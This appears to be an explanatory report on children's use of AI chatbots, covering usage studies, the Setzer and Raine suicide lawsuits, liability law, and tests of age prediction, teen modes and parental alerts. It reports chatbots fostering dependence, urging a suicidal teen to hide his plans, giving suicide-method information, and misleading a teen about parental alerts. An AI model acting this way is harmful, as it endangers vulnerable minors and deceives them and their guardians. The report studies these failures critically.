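Most young people never engaged in sexual role-play, but those who did came back to it more often than others came back for friendship or comfort. Young people also typed more on days that involved violence or sexual role-play than on days with any other theme. The violence category is broad enough to include a story in which a character blocks a punch, but the researchers also saw a lot of explicit role-play that combined sex and violence.

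Sexual role-play was more common among younger users. It came up on 11% to 19% of days among children under 12, while sexual or romantic role-play came up on 2% to 8% of days among 16- and 17-year-olds. The younger group contained only 429 users, so a few very active children could account for much of the difference. Older teenagers may also be better at avoiding monitoring, for example by using a friend's phone. Some users recorded as children were probably other people, because the birth years parents entered made eight users one year old.

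Much of the role-play took place on companion apps, but many young people sought emotional support from general-purpose chatbots. Of the 417 who sought support for feelings such as sadness or anxiety, more than 250 did so on ChatGPT. Research or regulation that covers only companion apps would therefore miss many of the conversations that worry parents.

Maheux and colleagues think their data underestimate risky use, since these children had unusually watchful parents and could switch the keyboard off. That seems plausible, but parents may also buy a monitoring app because their child is already taking risks, which would make the data overestimate risky use. Six of the nine researchers work for Aura, which sells its app to worried parents. The researchers also recorded only the child's side of each conversation, so they can't tell whether the child or the chatbot introduced the sex and violence.

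*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* analyses 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model classified as probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. Some describe chatbots that drifted into romantic or sexual role-play the user didn't want, which suggests that the chatbot sometimes leads the conversation there. Others describe struggling to stop using a chatbot, neglecting schoolwork, replacing friends with it, feeling guilty towards it, or grieving when a company changed it.

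These posts show what overreliance can be like, but not how common it is, because the researchers searched for terms related to attachment, distress and attempts to quit. Teenagers who casually used a companion and lost interest were unlikely to appear. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a similar limitation. It identified 84 risks from chat transcripts, Reddit discussions and reported incidents. Developers can use the list to decide what to test, but some of the listed risks may be very rare.

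### Advice, comfort and schoolwork

Most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice say it helps. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) examines how many people ask for such advice and whether they find it useful. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports that 19.2% of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 had sought it by November 2025, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Of those who had, 91.7% found it somewhat or very helpful.

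The sample includes young adults, and people aged 18 to 21 were far more likely to have asked for advice than those aged 12 to 14, so the rate among minors is probably below 19.2%. About 8% of the whole sample sought advice at least monthly, and about 1% daily or almost daily.

McBain and colleagues warn that users may rate chatbots' advice highly partly because chatbots tend to affirm what users say. But the alternative is often no help, since four in ten teenagers with a recent episode of major depression report receiving no mental health care. Chatbots also don't seem to be simply replacing doctors. Young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot too, though greater distress could explain both.

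Among those who sought advice, 63.3% had told nobody and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult, so an adult may never find out if the advice is bad. But some teenagers may be willing to ask only because it is private, and a good answer could help a child who is too ashamed to tell a parent. Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, found that 15% of minors who had experienced an online sexual interaction confided in a chatbot or asked it for guidance.

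Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, argue that chatbots should be a bridge to proven forms of support. They think a chatbot that only refuses to talk or gives out a crisis line number may protect its developer without meeting the teenager's immediate need. But they warn that open-ended, therapy-like conversations with an untested chatbot can reinforce dependence and false beliefs.

The benefits for schoolwork are even more widely reported. In the Pew survey, 26% of all teenagers said chatbots had been extremely or very helpful for schoolwork, 25% said somewhat helpful, and only 3% said they had been of little or no help. Teenagers were also more than twice as likely to expect AI to affect their own lives positively as negatively. But the mathematics trial with high-school students showed that students can finish an assignment more easily without learning more.

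The same conversation can have both good and bad effects. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old from Texas, told NPR that he uses chatbots to write practice questions. He was also so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?" The reassurance may have calmed him, but someone who needs to ask repeatedly may become less able to cope without it.

### Why unhappy teenagers might use chatbots more

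In the JED Foundation's survey, students who turned to AI when distressed were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, told NPR that the data don't show whether AI use contributed to these problems or whether students who were already struggling were more likely to use it.

Such a correlation can be misleading, because depression may lead students to use chatbots (reverse causation). Suppose that 200 of a school's 1,000 students are depressed, and that half of them confide in a chatbot, compared with a fifth of the other 800. Of the 260 students who confide in a chatbot, 100 (38%) are depressed. Of the 740 who don't, 100 (14%) are depressed. A survey would find that students who confide in chatbots are nearly three times as likely to be depressed, even if the chatbots had no effect on anyone.

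Self-selection could also bias the results. If researchers studied only students who chose to post online about their chatbot use, they might hear mostly from those who regretted it. A survey of the whole school would avoid this problem but would still rely on self-report. Some students would be too embarrassed to admit that they confide in a chatbot, and a depressed student might remember the conversations as worse than they were.

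At least one study of minors, the large survey in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, was longitudinal. It supports the idea that distress often comes first. Maheux told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest the influence may run both ways, with struggling children seeking out AI, which then makes their problems worse. Maheux and colleagues expect data soon from a study that follows a diverse group of young people over time.

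### Which harms have the best evidence?

Researchers know much more about what minors encounter on chatbots than about whether it hurts them. Exposure to sexual content is the best documented, because the keystroke study recorded it directly. Besides the sexual role-play, 16% of users asked for sexual material or information, ranging from questions about condoms to requests for naked images. Maheux and colleagues did not measure how this affected the children. They note that age-appropriate sexual exploration is normal for teenagers, but worry that chatbots may teach them to expect relationships without conflict or any need to care for the other person.

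The evidence that chatbots expose minors to self-harm content is also fairly good, though less direct. Some teenagers told Hinduja and Patchin that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm, and adults have tested chatbots by posing as teenagers. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, describes mixed results from such tests. In some, most chatbots offered crisis resources, and newer models responded better than older ones to explicit statements about suicide. But when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, posed as a 13-year-old who was self-harming, a chatbot gave harmful responses 44% of the time. These tests don't show how often real teenagers receive harmful responses.

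Emotional dependence has attracted the most research. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 articles on users of all ages, 36 of them about dependence. Many of these 36 were empirical studies that linked problematic use to symptoms of poor mental health. The Reddit posts show that some young people experience dependence, and the nonprofit Hopelab reports that it is among young people's greatest fears about AI.

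Severe dependence is probably uncommon among young users as a whole. In the keystroke data, the typical user typed into AI apps on only four days in nine months, although one user did so on 247 of the 273 days. Actual use was higher, because the data exclude websites and typing on other keyboards. But the Common Sense Media survey also found little attachment. Only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot", and 4% of young people named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without. However, the adult trial that separated wanting from liking suggests that people can depend on something they don't much enjoy.

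There is less evidence that chatbots displace relationships. Some of the Reddit posts describe this, and adults who gave up AI for two weeks met more people in person, but they had mostly used AI for work. A teenager who chats with an AI late at night might otherwise have been messaging a friend, watching videos or sleeping. Diel and colleagues reviewed 32 theoretical articles on the general risks, and only one argued that heavy use could harm children's social and emotional development.

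The evidence that chatbots cause depression in minors is weaker still. The JED Foundation's correlation could exist entirely because depression leads young people to use chatbots more, and in the month-long trial with adults, a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on depression. These findings don't rule out harm to a vulnerable minority. In *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2025), the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi says that children who are already lonely or isolated are probably at greater risk. She advises parents to watch for a child who withdraws from friends or can't control their chatbot use.

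The evidence is weakest for delusional beliefs. Diel and colleagues found only seven articles that focused on "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that develop or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot, and most of that work is theoretical. A chatbot that agrees with everything could plausibly strengthen a delusion, but someone who is becoming psychotic may also spend more time with a chatbot. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened the distress.

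Like the adult trials, these surveys are too small to detect the rarest and most serious outcomes, and they can't include anyone who has died. Investigators have to study those outcomes through individual cases.

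## What do the deaths and court cases establish?

Two of the best-documented cases concern American teenagers who died by suicide after months of conversation with chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, 14, used companion characters on Character.AI, and Adam Raine, 16, used ChatGPT. Both families sued and quoted the conversations in court papers, so outsiders can read some of what a chatbot wrote to a child in crisis. But the families chose the quotations, and by early December 2026 neither case had a reported verdict.

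### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its two founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida quoted several of Sewell's conversations in her ruling on whether the suit could go ahead, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025).

Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. In one conversation, he told a character called Daenerys that he felt meaningless but would keep living so they could be together. The character asked him to "stay loyal to me" and to ignore the romantic interest of other women. Some exchanges with another character were sexual. In his last messages, sent in February 2024 shortly before he died, Sewell asked Daenerys what would happen if he came home right then, and the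 character encouraged him to.

Those last messages don't mention death. They read as a farewell to anyone who knows what happened next, but a language model could have produced the same reply by continuing the love story, without detecting any danger. If so, the more serious failure came earlier, when the app let a character continue a romantic role-play with a 14-year-old. The suit also cites remarks that characters made about suicide in other conversations.

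The family alleges that Sewell became addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew to his bedroom, quit the basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who didn't know about Character.AI diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In an undated journal entry, Sewell wrote that he couldn't go a day without Daenerys and that they both became depressed when they were apart.

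The journal is better evidence of attachment than the family's later account, because Sewell wrote it himself before there was a lawsuit. But it can't show whether the attachment made him unhappy or whether he turned to Daenerys because he was already unhappy. It is also unclear how real he thought the character was. The family says he lacked the maturity to understand that it wasn't real, and in the journal he described it as having feelings. But in the chats he used invented names for himself, as someone playing a role would. He may have believed both that the character was real and that it wasn't, as many younger children do with chatbots.

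In the suit, the family blames features that made the characters seem human. The characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm", showed moving dots as if typing and often insisted that they were real people. One claimed to be a licensed therapist. The family also objects that the app didn't check users' ages and had a 12+ rating until August 2024. Over the longer term, they allege, the company used Sewell's data to hold his attention, which produced more data for training its models. Garcia (2025) testified to the US Senate that chatbot memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

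Character Technologies mostly responded with legal arguments, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case has to assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true. According to the Free Speech Center, the company said it cared deeply about its users' safety, and its lawyers warned that a ruling against it could have a "chilling effect" on the industry. Google told ABC7 News that it was entirely separate from Character.AI and had not designed or managed any part of the app (*Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*).

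### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. According to his parents' *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, by late autumn he was telling it about feeling lonely and empty. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", and that ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. Later, Adam wrote that he wanted someone to find evidence of his plans and stop him. ChatGPT urged him to keep the evidence hidden and make their chat "the first place where someone actually sees you". The complaint also quotes replies that gave him information about suicide methods. He died in April 2025.

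His parents blame ChatGPT's memory for personal details, human-like empathy, flattery, tendency to prolong conversations and constant availability. They say his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. They also blame two changes to OpenAI's rules. In May 2024, the company replaced outright refusals to discuss self-harm with an instruction to let users "feel heard and understood" and not to end the conversation. In February 2025, it removed self-harm from its list of prohibited content, although it still told the model to take extra care.

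The family points out that Adam's use rose sharply after the second change. But if his condition was also getting worse, he might have used ChatGPT more under the old rules too. The GPT-4o update known for flattering users can't have contributed, because OpenAI released it about two weeks after he died. The family's claims concern the version before it.

Tech Policy Press reports that, according to the suit, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. ChatGPT's count may include replies that directed him to a suicide hotline, which makes the comparison of mentions less damning. The flags matter more because they indicate that OpenAI had a working way to detect the danger, though they don't prove that any employee saw it.

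OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. The company says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Claims Journal, 2025). Its lawyers also say that Adam disguised his intentions to get around warnings, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) calls the family's excerpts "selective" and says that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

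Both accounts can be largely true. ChatGPT could have recommended a hotline a hundred times and still told Adam to keep his secret when he wanted to be found. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes OpenAI's warning that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" over a long exchange, so a chatbot that first offers a hotline may eventually give an answer that breaks its own rules. The warning supports the family's claim that long conversations were particularly dangerous, but OpenAI wrote it after Adam's death, so it doesn't establish when the company knew about the problem.

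### Is a chatbot a product?

Companies are usually liable for an accident only if they were careless. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes even without carelessness. Character Technologies argued that this rule did not apply because its app was a service.

Conway found that the app was a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions" within it. One precedent was a Florida case about a driver who hit someone, allegedly because the Lyft app was distracting. The court treated the Lyft app as a product because the alleged defect was in how it worked, not in any idea it expressed. Conway classed the missing age checks and human mannerisms as alleged design defects. The sexual conversations and remarks about suicide were content, but she reasoned that the alleged design defects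 had made them possible.

The law professor Eric Goldman rejects this distinction in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are a form of expression. His objection is hard to answer for sycophancy, because a model's general tendency to agree comes from training, which sounds like a design defect, but appears only in the words the model produces. A missing age check is much easier to separate from content.

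Other courts may decide differently. The ruling in Sewell's case came from a federal trial court in Florida, so judges in California, where the Raine case is, don't have to follow it. In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), a Los Angeles County Superior Court judge held that social media platforms were not products.

### Is its output protected speech?

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the whole suit. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

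Conway's reasoning resembles the philosophical dispute about intent. The company had compared its characters to video games, which the Constitution protects. She replied that games are protected because they communicate ideas, and that the company hadn't explained how text assembled by a language model does the same. She cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions about content to an AI.

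Goldman calls the ruling plainly wrong, because speech is words strung together, and thinks the proper question is who is speaking. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls Judge Conway's analysis cursory. If Conway's approach survived, a company's free-speech defence would be weakest when a model learned guilt trips that nobody had asked for. A designer who deliberately wrote a clingy character could more easily claim to be expressing something, but would also be easier to blame for the result.

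### Does Section 230 protect AI companies?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post, such as a cruel comment by a forum member. OpenAI has used this defence against the Raines, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*.

The defence fits a chatbot poorly because the chatbot writes the reply itself. No other person had posted the sentence about Adam's brother, though a company could answer that the model learned from other people's writing and responds to the user's prompts. Character.AI is a somewhat harder case because users can create and share characters. Sewell's mother alleges that even these characters depend mainly on the company's own programming and training data.

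In *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, Stan (2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. The ruling in Sewell's case doesn't discuss Section 230, so it isn't an example of this.

### How can anyone prove what caused a suicide?

Florida law doesn't usually hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide unless they had a duty to that person. A hospital takes on such a duty when it has a patient in its custody. Conway saw no legal support for treating Character Technologies as if it had Sewell in custody, but she accepted another basis for a duty of care. By releasing the app, the company had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that it could control.

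Some of the evidence for foreseeability came from Google, where the founders had developed an earlier chatbot. According to the suit, Google refused to release that chatbot in 2021, and its employees warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, which is close to the ELIZA effect. Conway found that, if the allegations are true, these warnings could support the claim that Google knew the later product was defective. Goldman replies that either company may have fixed the problem in the meantime, which a judge can't consider this early in the case.

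Whether a company could have foreseen harm depends heavily on what the user typed. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would have more difficulty arguing this about Adam, who discussed suicide openly and whose messages set off hundreds of automatic flags.

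Even if a company neglected a duty, the family in a civil case must generally persuade a jury that this neglect more likely than not contributed to the death. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts help OpenAI's defense, because he might have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that he got information about suicide from a website and another AI system. But his earlier suicidal thoughts don't rule out that ChatGPT contributed to his death. A chatbot may be most dangerous to someone already at risk, as the experiment by Williams and colleagues with vulnerable simulated users suggests.

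The family's best evidence may be the message in which ChatGPT told Adam to keep his plans hidden. For this part of the argument, they need to show only that a different reply would probably have led someone to find out and help. That is still uncertain, but it is a much narrower claim than that ChatGPT caused his despair or suicidal thoughts.

Statistics could help if researchers knew how much chatbots change the risk of suicide. Suppose that a chatbot increases the risk for some of its users and never lowers it. The share of deaths among users that it causes is then

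share = (risk with the chatbot − risk without it) / risk with the chatbot

Nobody has measured the real numbers, but suppose a chatbot raised the risk from 10 to 15 deaths per 100,000 people. It would then be causing a third of the deaths (5 of 15), yet any particular death, judged on these numbers alone, would probably have happened anyway. The risk would have to more than double before the chatbot was the probable cause of a particular death.

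Lawsuits also can't show how common such deaths are. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At roughly the worldwide suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, about 80,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A few dozen lawsuits could therefore cover only a small share of the deaths ChatGPT contributed to, or they could include many that it did nothing to cause. Families can sue only if they find the conversations. Court records also leave out teenagers who called a hotline because a chatbot suggested it.

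If the transcripts are complete and authentic, they can prove that a failure happened. If ChatGPT told a suicidal 16-year-old to hide his plans from his family, that was a serious failure and a process harm, whether or not it changed what he did next.

### What the settlements left undecided

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Sewell's mother and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or contributed to Sewell's death, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's views on speech and products. Conway had let most of the claims continue, including one for deceptive business practices based partly on characters claiming to be real, but she decided only that the claims were plausible enough to go ahead.

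The suits against OpenAI have continued. The table shows where the main proceedings stood at the latest reports.

| Proceeding | Started | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer's family against Character.AI and Google | 2024 | Settled in January 2026 |
| Adam Raine's family against OpenAI | August 2025 | No reported verdict |
| Twelve other-harm and death suits against OpenAI, grouped in San Francisco | Grouped in February 2026 | More suits expected to join |
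| Florida against OpenAI | June 2026 | Pending |
| Eight more states against OpenAI | 14 October 2026 | Newly filed |
| Four individuals against OpenAI | 14 October 2026 | Expected to join the San Francisco group |
| Class action over children's data against OpenAI | 13 October 2026 | Newly filed |
| Character Technologies' bankruptcy | 12 October 2026 | Sale of assets planned |

The cases grouped in San Francisco raise similar questions and are before one court. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the judge who approved the grouping also paused the cases until a trial judge took over. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or gave people information about self-harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

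Some of the suits concern adults. One involves Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker who killed his mother and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes the claim that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. A court has let the suit proceed, which again does not mean it found the claim true.

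### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The filing isn't an admission that the families were right, and it doesn't show how much the lawsuits contributed, though headlines linked the bankruptcy to the teenagers' deaths.

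The bankruptcy could make it harder for other families to get compensation. A filing generally pauses private lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid claims must compete with its other creditors. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and an opening bid of $20 million for the company's assets. Families who have not settled therefore have more reason to pursue Google. Conway had allowed claims that Google supplied a component of the app and knowingly assisted Character.AI, but the case settled before those claims were tried.

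### States call it manipulation

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Stan reports that the state's 83-page complaint links ChatGPT to suicides and mass shootings and seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. British Columbia had sued in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

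The eight states make the most direct legal claim so far about manipulation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states cite sycophancy and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI works to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. To prove that purpose, the states will need evidence of what OpenAI's staff wanted or knew, such as internal messages, because the GPT-4o episode shows that training can make a model more sycophantic without anyone intending it.

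Their main accusation is that OpenAI told parents and other consumers that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. This is easier to prove because, under consumer protection law, a state can generally win by showing that a company misled people, without proving that the product caused a particular death. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT.

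OpenAI responds that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls that it introduced after the Raines sued. The states have a recent precedent for continuing their case, since Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on social media (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

If these cases reach discovery, the states can demand OpenAI's internal records. The software that flagged Adam's messages presumably scored other users' messages too. Those scores could show how many other minors sent similar messages, and ChatGPT's replies could show how often it encouraged them to seek help or to keep quiet.

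## What have companies changed, and how well do the changes work?

Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters after Sewell Setzer's family sued the company. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT after Adam Raine's family sued it, and later added a separate mode for teenagers. Companies have also tried to detect users' ages, limit romantic role-play, remind people to take breaks, make clear that the chatbot is an AI, and direct users in crisis to human help. Some US states now require several of these measures.

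### Taking the chatbot away

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would ban minors from chatting with its chatbots, and the ban took effect on 25 November. According to Fortune (2025), the company first limited minors to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that minors could still generate images and reread their old chats.

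The ban removes the risk of manipulation for the minors it reaches, because characters can't reply to them and so can't send pleas to stay. But the company has to know who is under 18, which it initially estimated from the kind of character a user chose to talk to. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, describes the platform's enforcement of age limits as weak and signing up with a false age as easy. The evidence that minors still get around the ban is anecdotal.

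Losing a companion suddenly could also hurt a teenager who depends on it. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports a bioethics professor's warning that the ban itself might put some young people at risk of self-harm. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, one user says the app had helped with their mental health, but they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Other users wanted the company to block sexual content but keep emotional support and creative writing.

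A common objection to bans is that they drive teenagers to apps with fewer safeguards. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, an October review of 100 studies of AI and young people, warns that abrupt restrictions may do this (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives to Character.AI, and smaller developers trying to attract them. The threads show that some teenagers looked for a replacement, but not how many found one, and those who simply stopped using such apps had little reason to post.

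Even if many teenagers did move to other apps, the ban could still reduce harm overall. If a third of the banned teenagers switched to another app and the rest gave up companions, the new app would have to be more than three times as harmful per user as the old one for total harm from chatbots to rise. That is possible if a small developer has no moderation. The calculation also ignores any comfort that teenagers lose. The company behind the Aura monitoring app ended its study of what minors typed about two months before the ban. Repeating the study would show whether use of other companions rose when Character.AI closed its chats.

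### Guessing who is under 18

Since January 2026, OpenAI has used software to estimate which ChatGPT accounts belong to minors. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as the account's age, the times of day the user is active and the age the user gave. If the software estimates that a user is under 18, it applies the protections for teenagers. An adult can remove them by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

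Any company using a system like this has to decide how much evidence is enough to treat someone as a minor. The table uses a hypothetical million accounts registered to adults, of which 50,000 really belong to minors. Its error rates are invented but plausible.

| Setting | Minors missed | Adults misclassified | Number of minors missed | Number of adults misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30% | 1% | 15,000 | 9,500 |
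| Medium | 12% | 5% | 6,000 | 47,500 |
| Strict | 3% | 20% | 1,500 | 190,000 |

Moving from the lenient to the medium setting correctly identifies 9,000 more minors but misclassifies 38,000 more adults, or about four adults for each extra minor. Moving from medium to strict misclassifies about 32 more adults for each extra minor identified. Because adults greatly outnumber minors here, even the medium setting puts more adults than minors into the teenage mode.

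More evidence can reduce some of these errors. Educated Guesswork distinguishes random errors from deterministic ones. A few unusual late nights might mislead the system only briefly, but a middle-school teacher will keep asking about middle-school homework, so more evidence may not correct that error.

The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI's system classed about 12% of minors as adults, at a time when ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week. Probably far fewer than 12 million minors received the adult version, because those who give their real age don't depend on the prediction. The 12% also means little without the error rate for adults, since a system that classed everyone as a minor would miss no minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were put in the teenage mode and objected to giving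 up their privacy to leave it.

Testers from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tried to trigger ChatGPT's age-prediction system in September. On accounts registered to 19-year-olds, they sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, discussing puberty and locker combinations and sometimes stating that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies, but the accounts never switched to the teenage mode. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI said that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some weaker protections in the meantime. The test may therefore have ended before the system had made its prediction. But two weeks is a long wait after a child has stated their age, and OpenAI could apply the full protections while it checks.

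### An "unacceptable risk" rating

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of instructions, filters and settings for accounts that seem to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds, not a separate app. On 7 October, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the problems were fixed. The testers had sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

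Some of the most important protections worked. ChatGPT generally refused to help with suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and it turned down every request for romantic or sexual role-play. But the rating depends largely on ChatGPT's failure to direct teenagers in crisis to help. Three psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, and the testers sent them to ChatGPT before and after the launch.

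| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT therefore fell far short of the Institute's 95% standard, giving no resource in more than a quarter of cases. After the launch, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm and from 63% to 3% for depression, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. Common Sense Media (2025) also found, in an earlier test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, that the chatbots handled explicit talk of suicide better than talk of other mental health conditions.

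The test is weaker evidence that the teenage mode made things worse. The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could be chance, and the Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. A hotline also isn't always the best answer, and ChatGPT suggested a trusted adult more often than before. The loss of follow-up questions is harder to defend. Before the launch, nearly all of these replies included a question, often about whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but afterwards only 13% did.

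OpenAI says its own, larger dataset shows that minors saw more hotline information during the period. Both findings could be true, because the total would rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT or discussed a crisis, even if each was less likely to see it.

### Alerts that may not arrive

A parent who links their account to a teenager's can receive an alert if OpenAI's software detects signs of suicide, self-harm, violence or an eating disorder. The Youth AI Safety Institute set up more than a dozen new linked accounts, on which testers playing troubled teenagers talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no alerts arrived. On accounts with weeks of such conversations, the testers received four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious message, and two came after the launch, within an hour. The Institute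 concludes that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

OpenAI replies that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active, since accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The Institute found that some accounts had been linked for longer, so the delay doesn't explain why those accounts produced no alerts. But the Institute doesn't say how many there were, and four alerts are too few to establish what triggers one. A parent can't take the lack of an alert as a sign that all is well.

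Faster alerts are possible. When the Institute tested mental health apps made for teenagers, similar messages led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. But an alert can endanger a child. One of the fictional teenagers had an abusive father and feared what would happen if he found out. Saha and colleagues note that children may stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect it to tell their parents. In one test, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact their parents, although alerts were switched on. That may be literally true if separate software sends the alerts, but it could mislead a teenager about who might find out.

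The other parental controls are easy to avoid. Teenagers can unlink their accounts at any time, and can get around Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is supposed to be unavailable, by changing the time zone on their device. During Study Hours, when ChatGPT should guide students instead of doing their homework, they can delete a short prefix from their message and get the answer. OpenAI told Fried that this last option is intentional. Many families may never set up the controls. The Youth AI Safety Institute says in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls on social media don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

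### Still talking like a friend

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with minors, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. To check whether ChatGPT follows these rules, the Youth AI Safety Institute sent 168 prompts about everyday life and relationships from accounts aged 13 and 17. Most replies were practically the same as before the launch. ChatGPT said its favourite colour was "probably deep blue". When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it validated the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

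A favourite colour is harmless make-believe for many teenagers. The reply about friends is more worrying, because it weakens advice that might have led the teenager to use ChatGPT less. ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when testers described a threat from another person, such as a stranger online, but rarely did so when the possible problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. The Institute also objects to phrases such as "I understand". That seems too strict, since feeling understood is much of what makes chatbots comforting.

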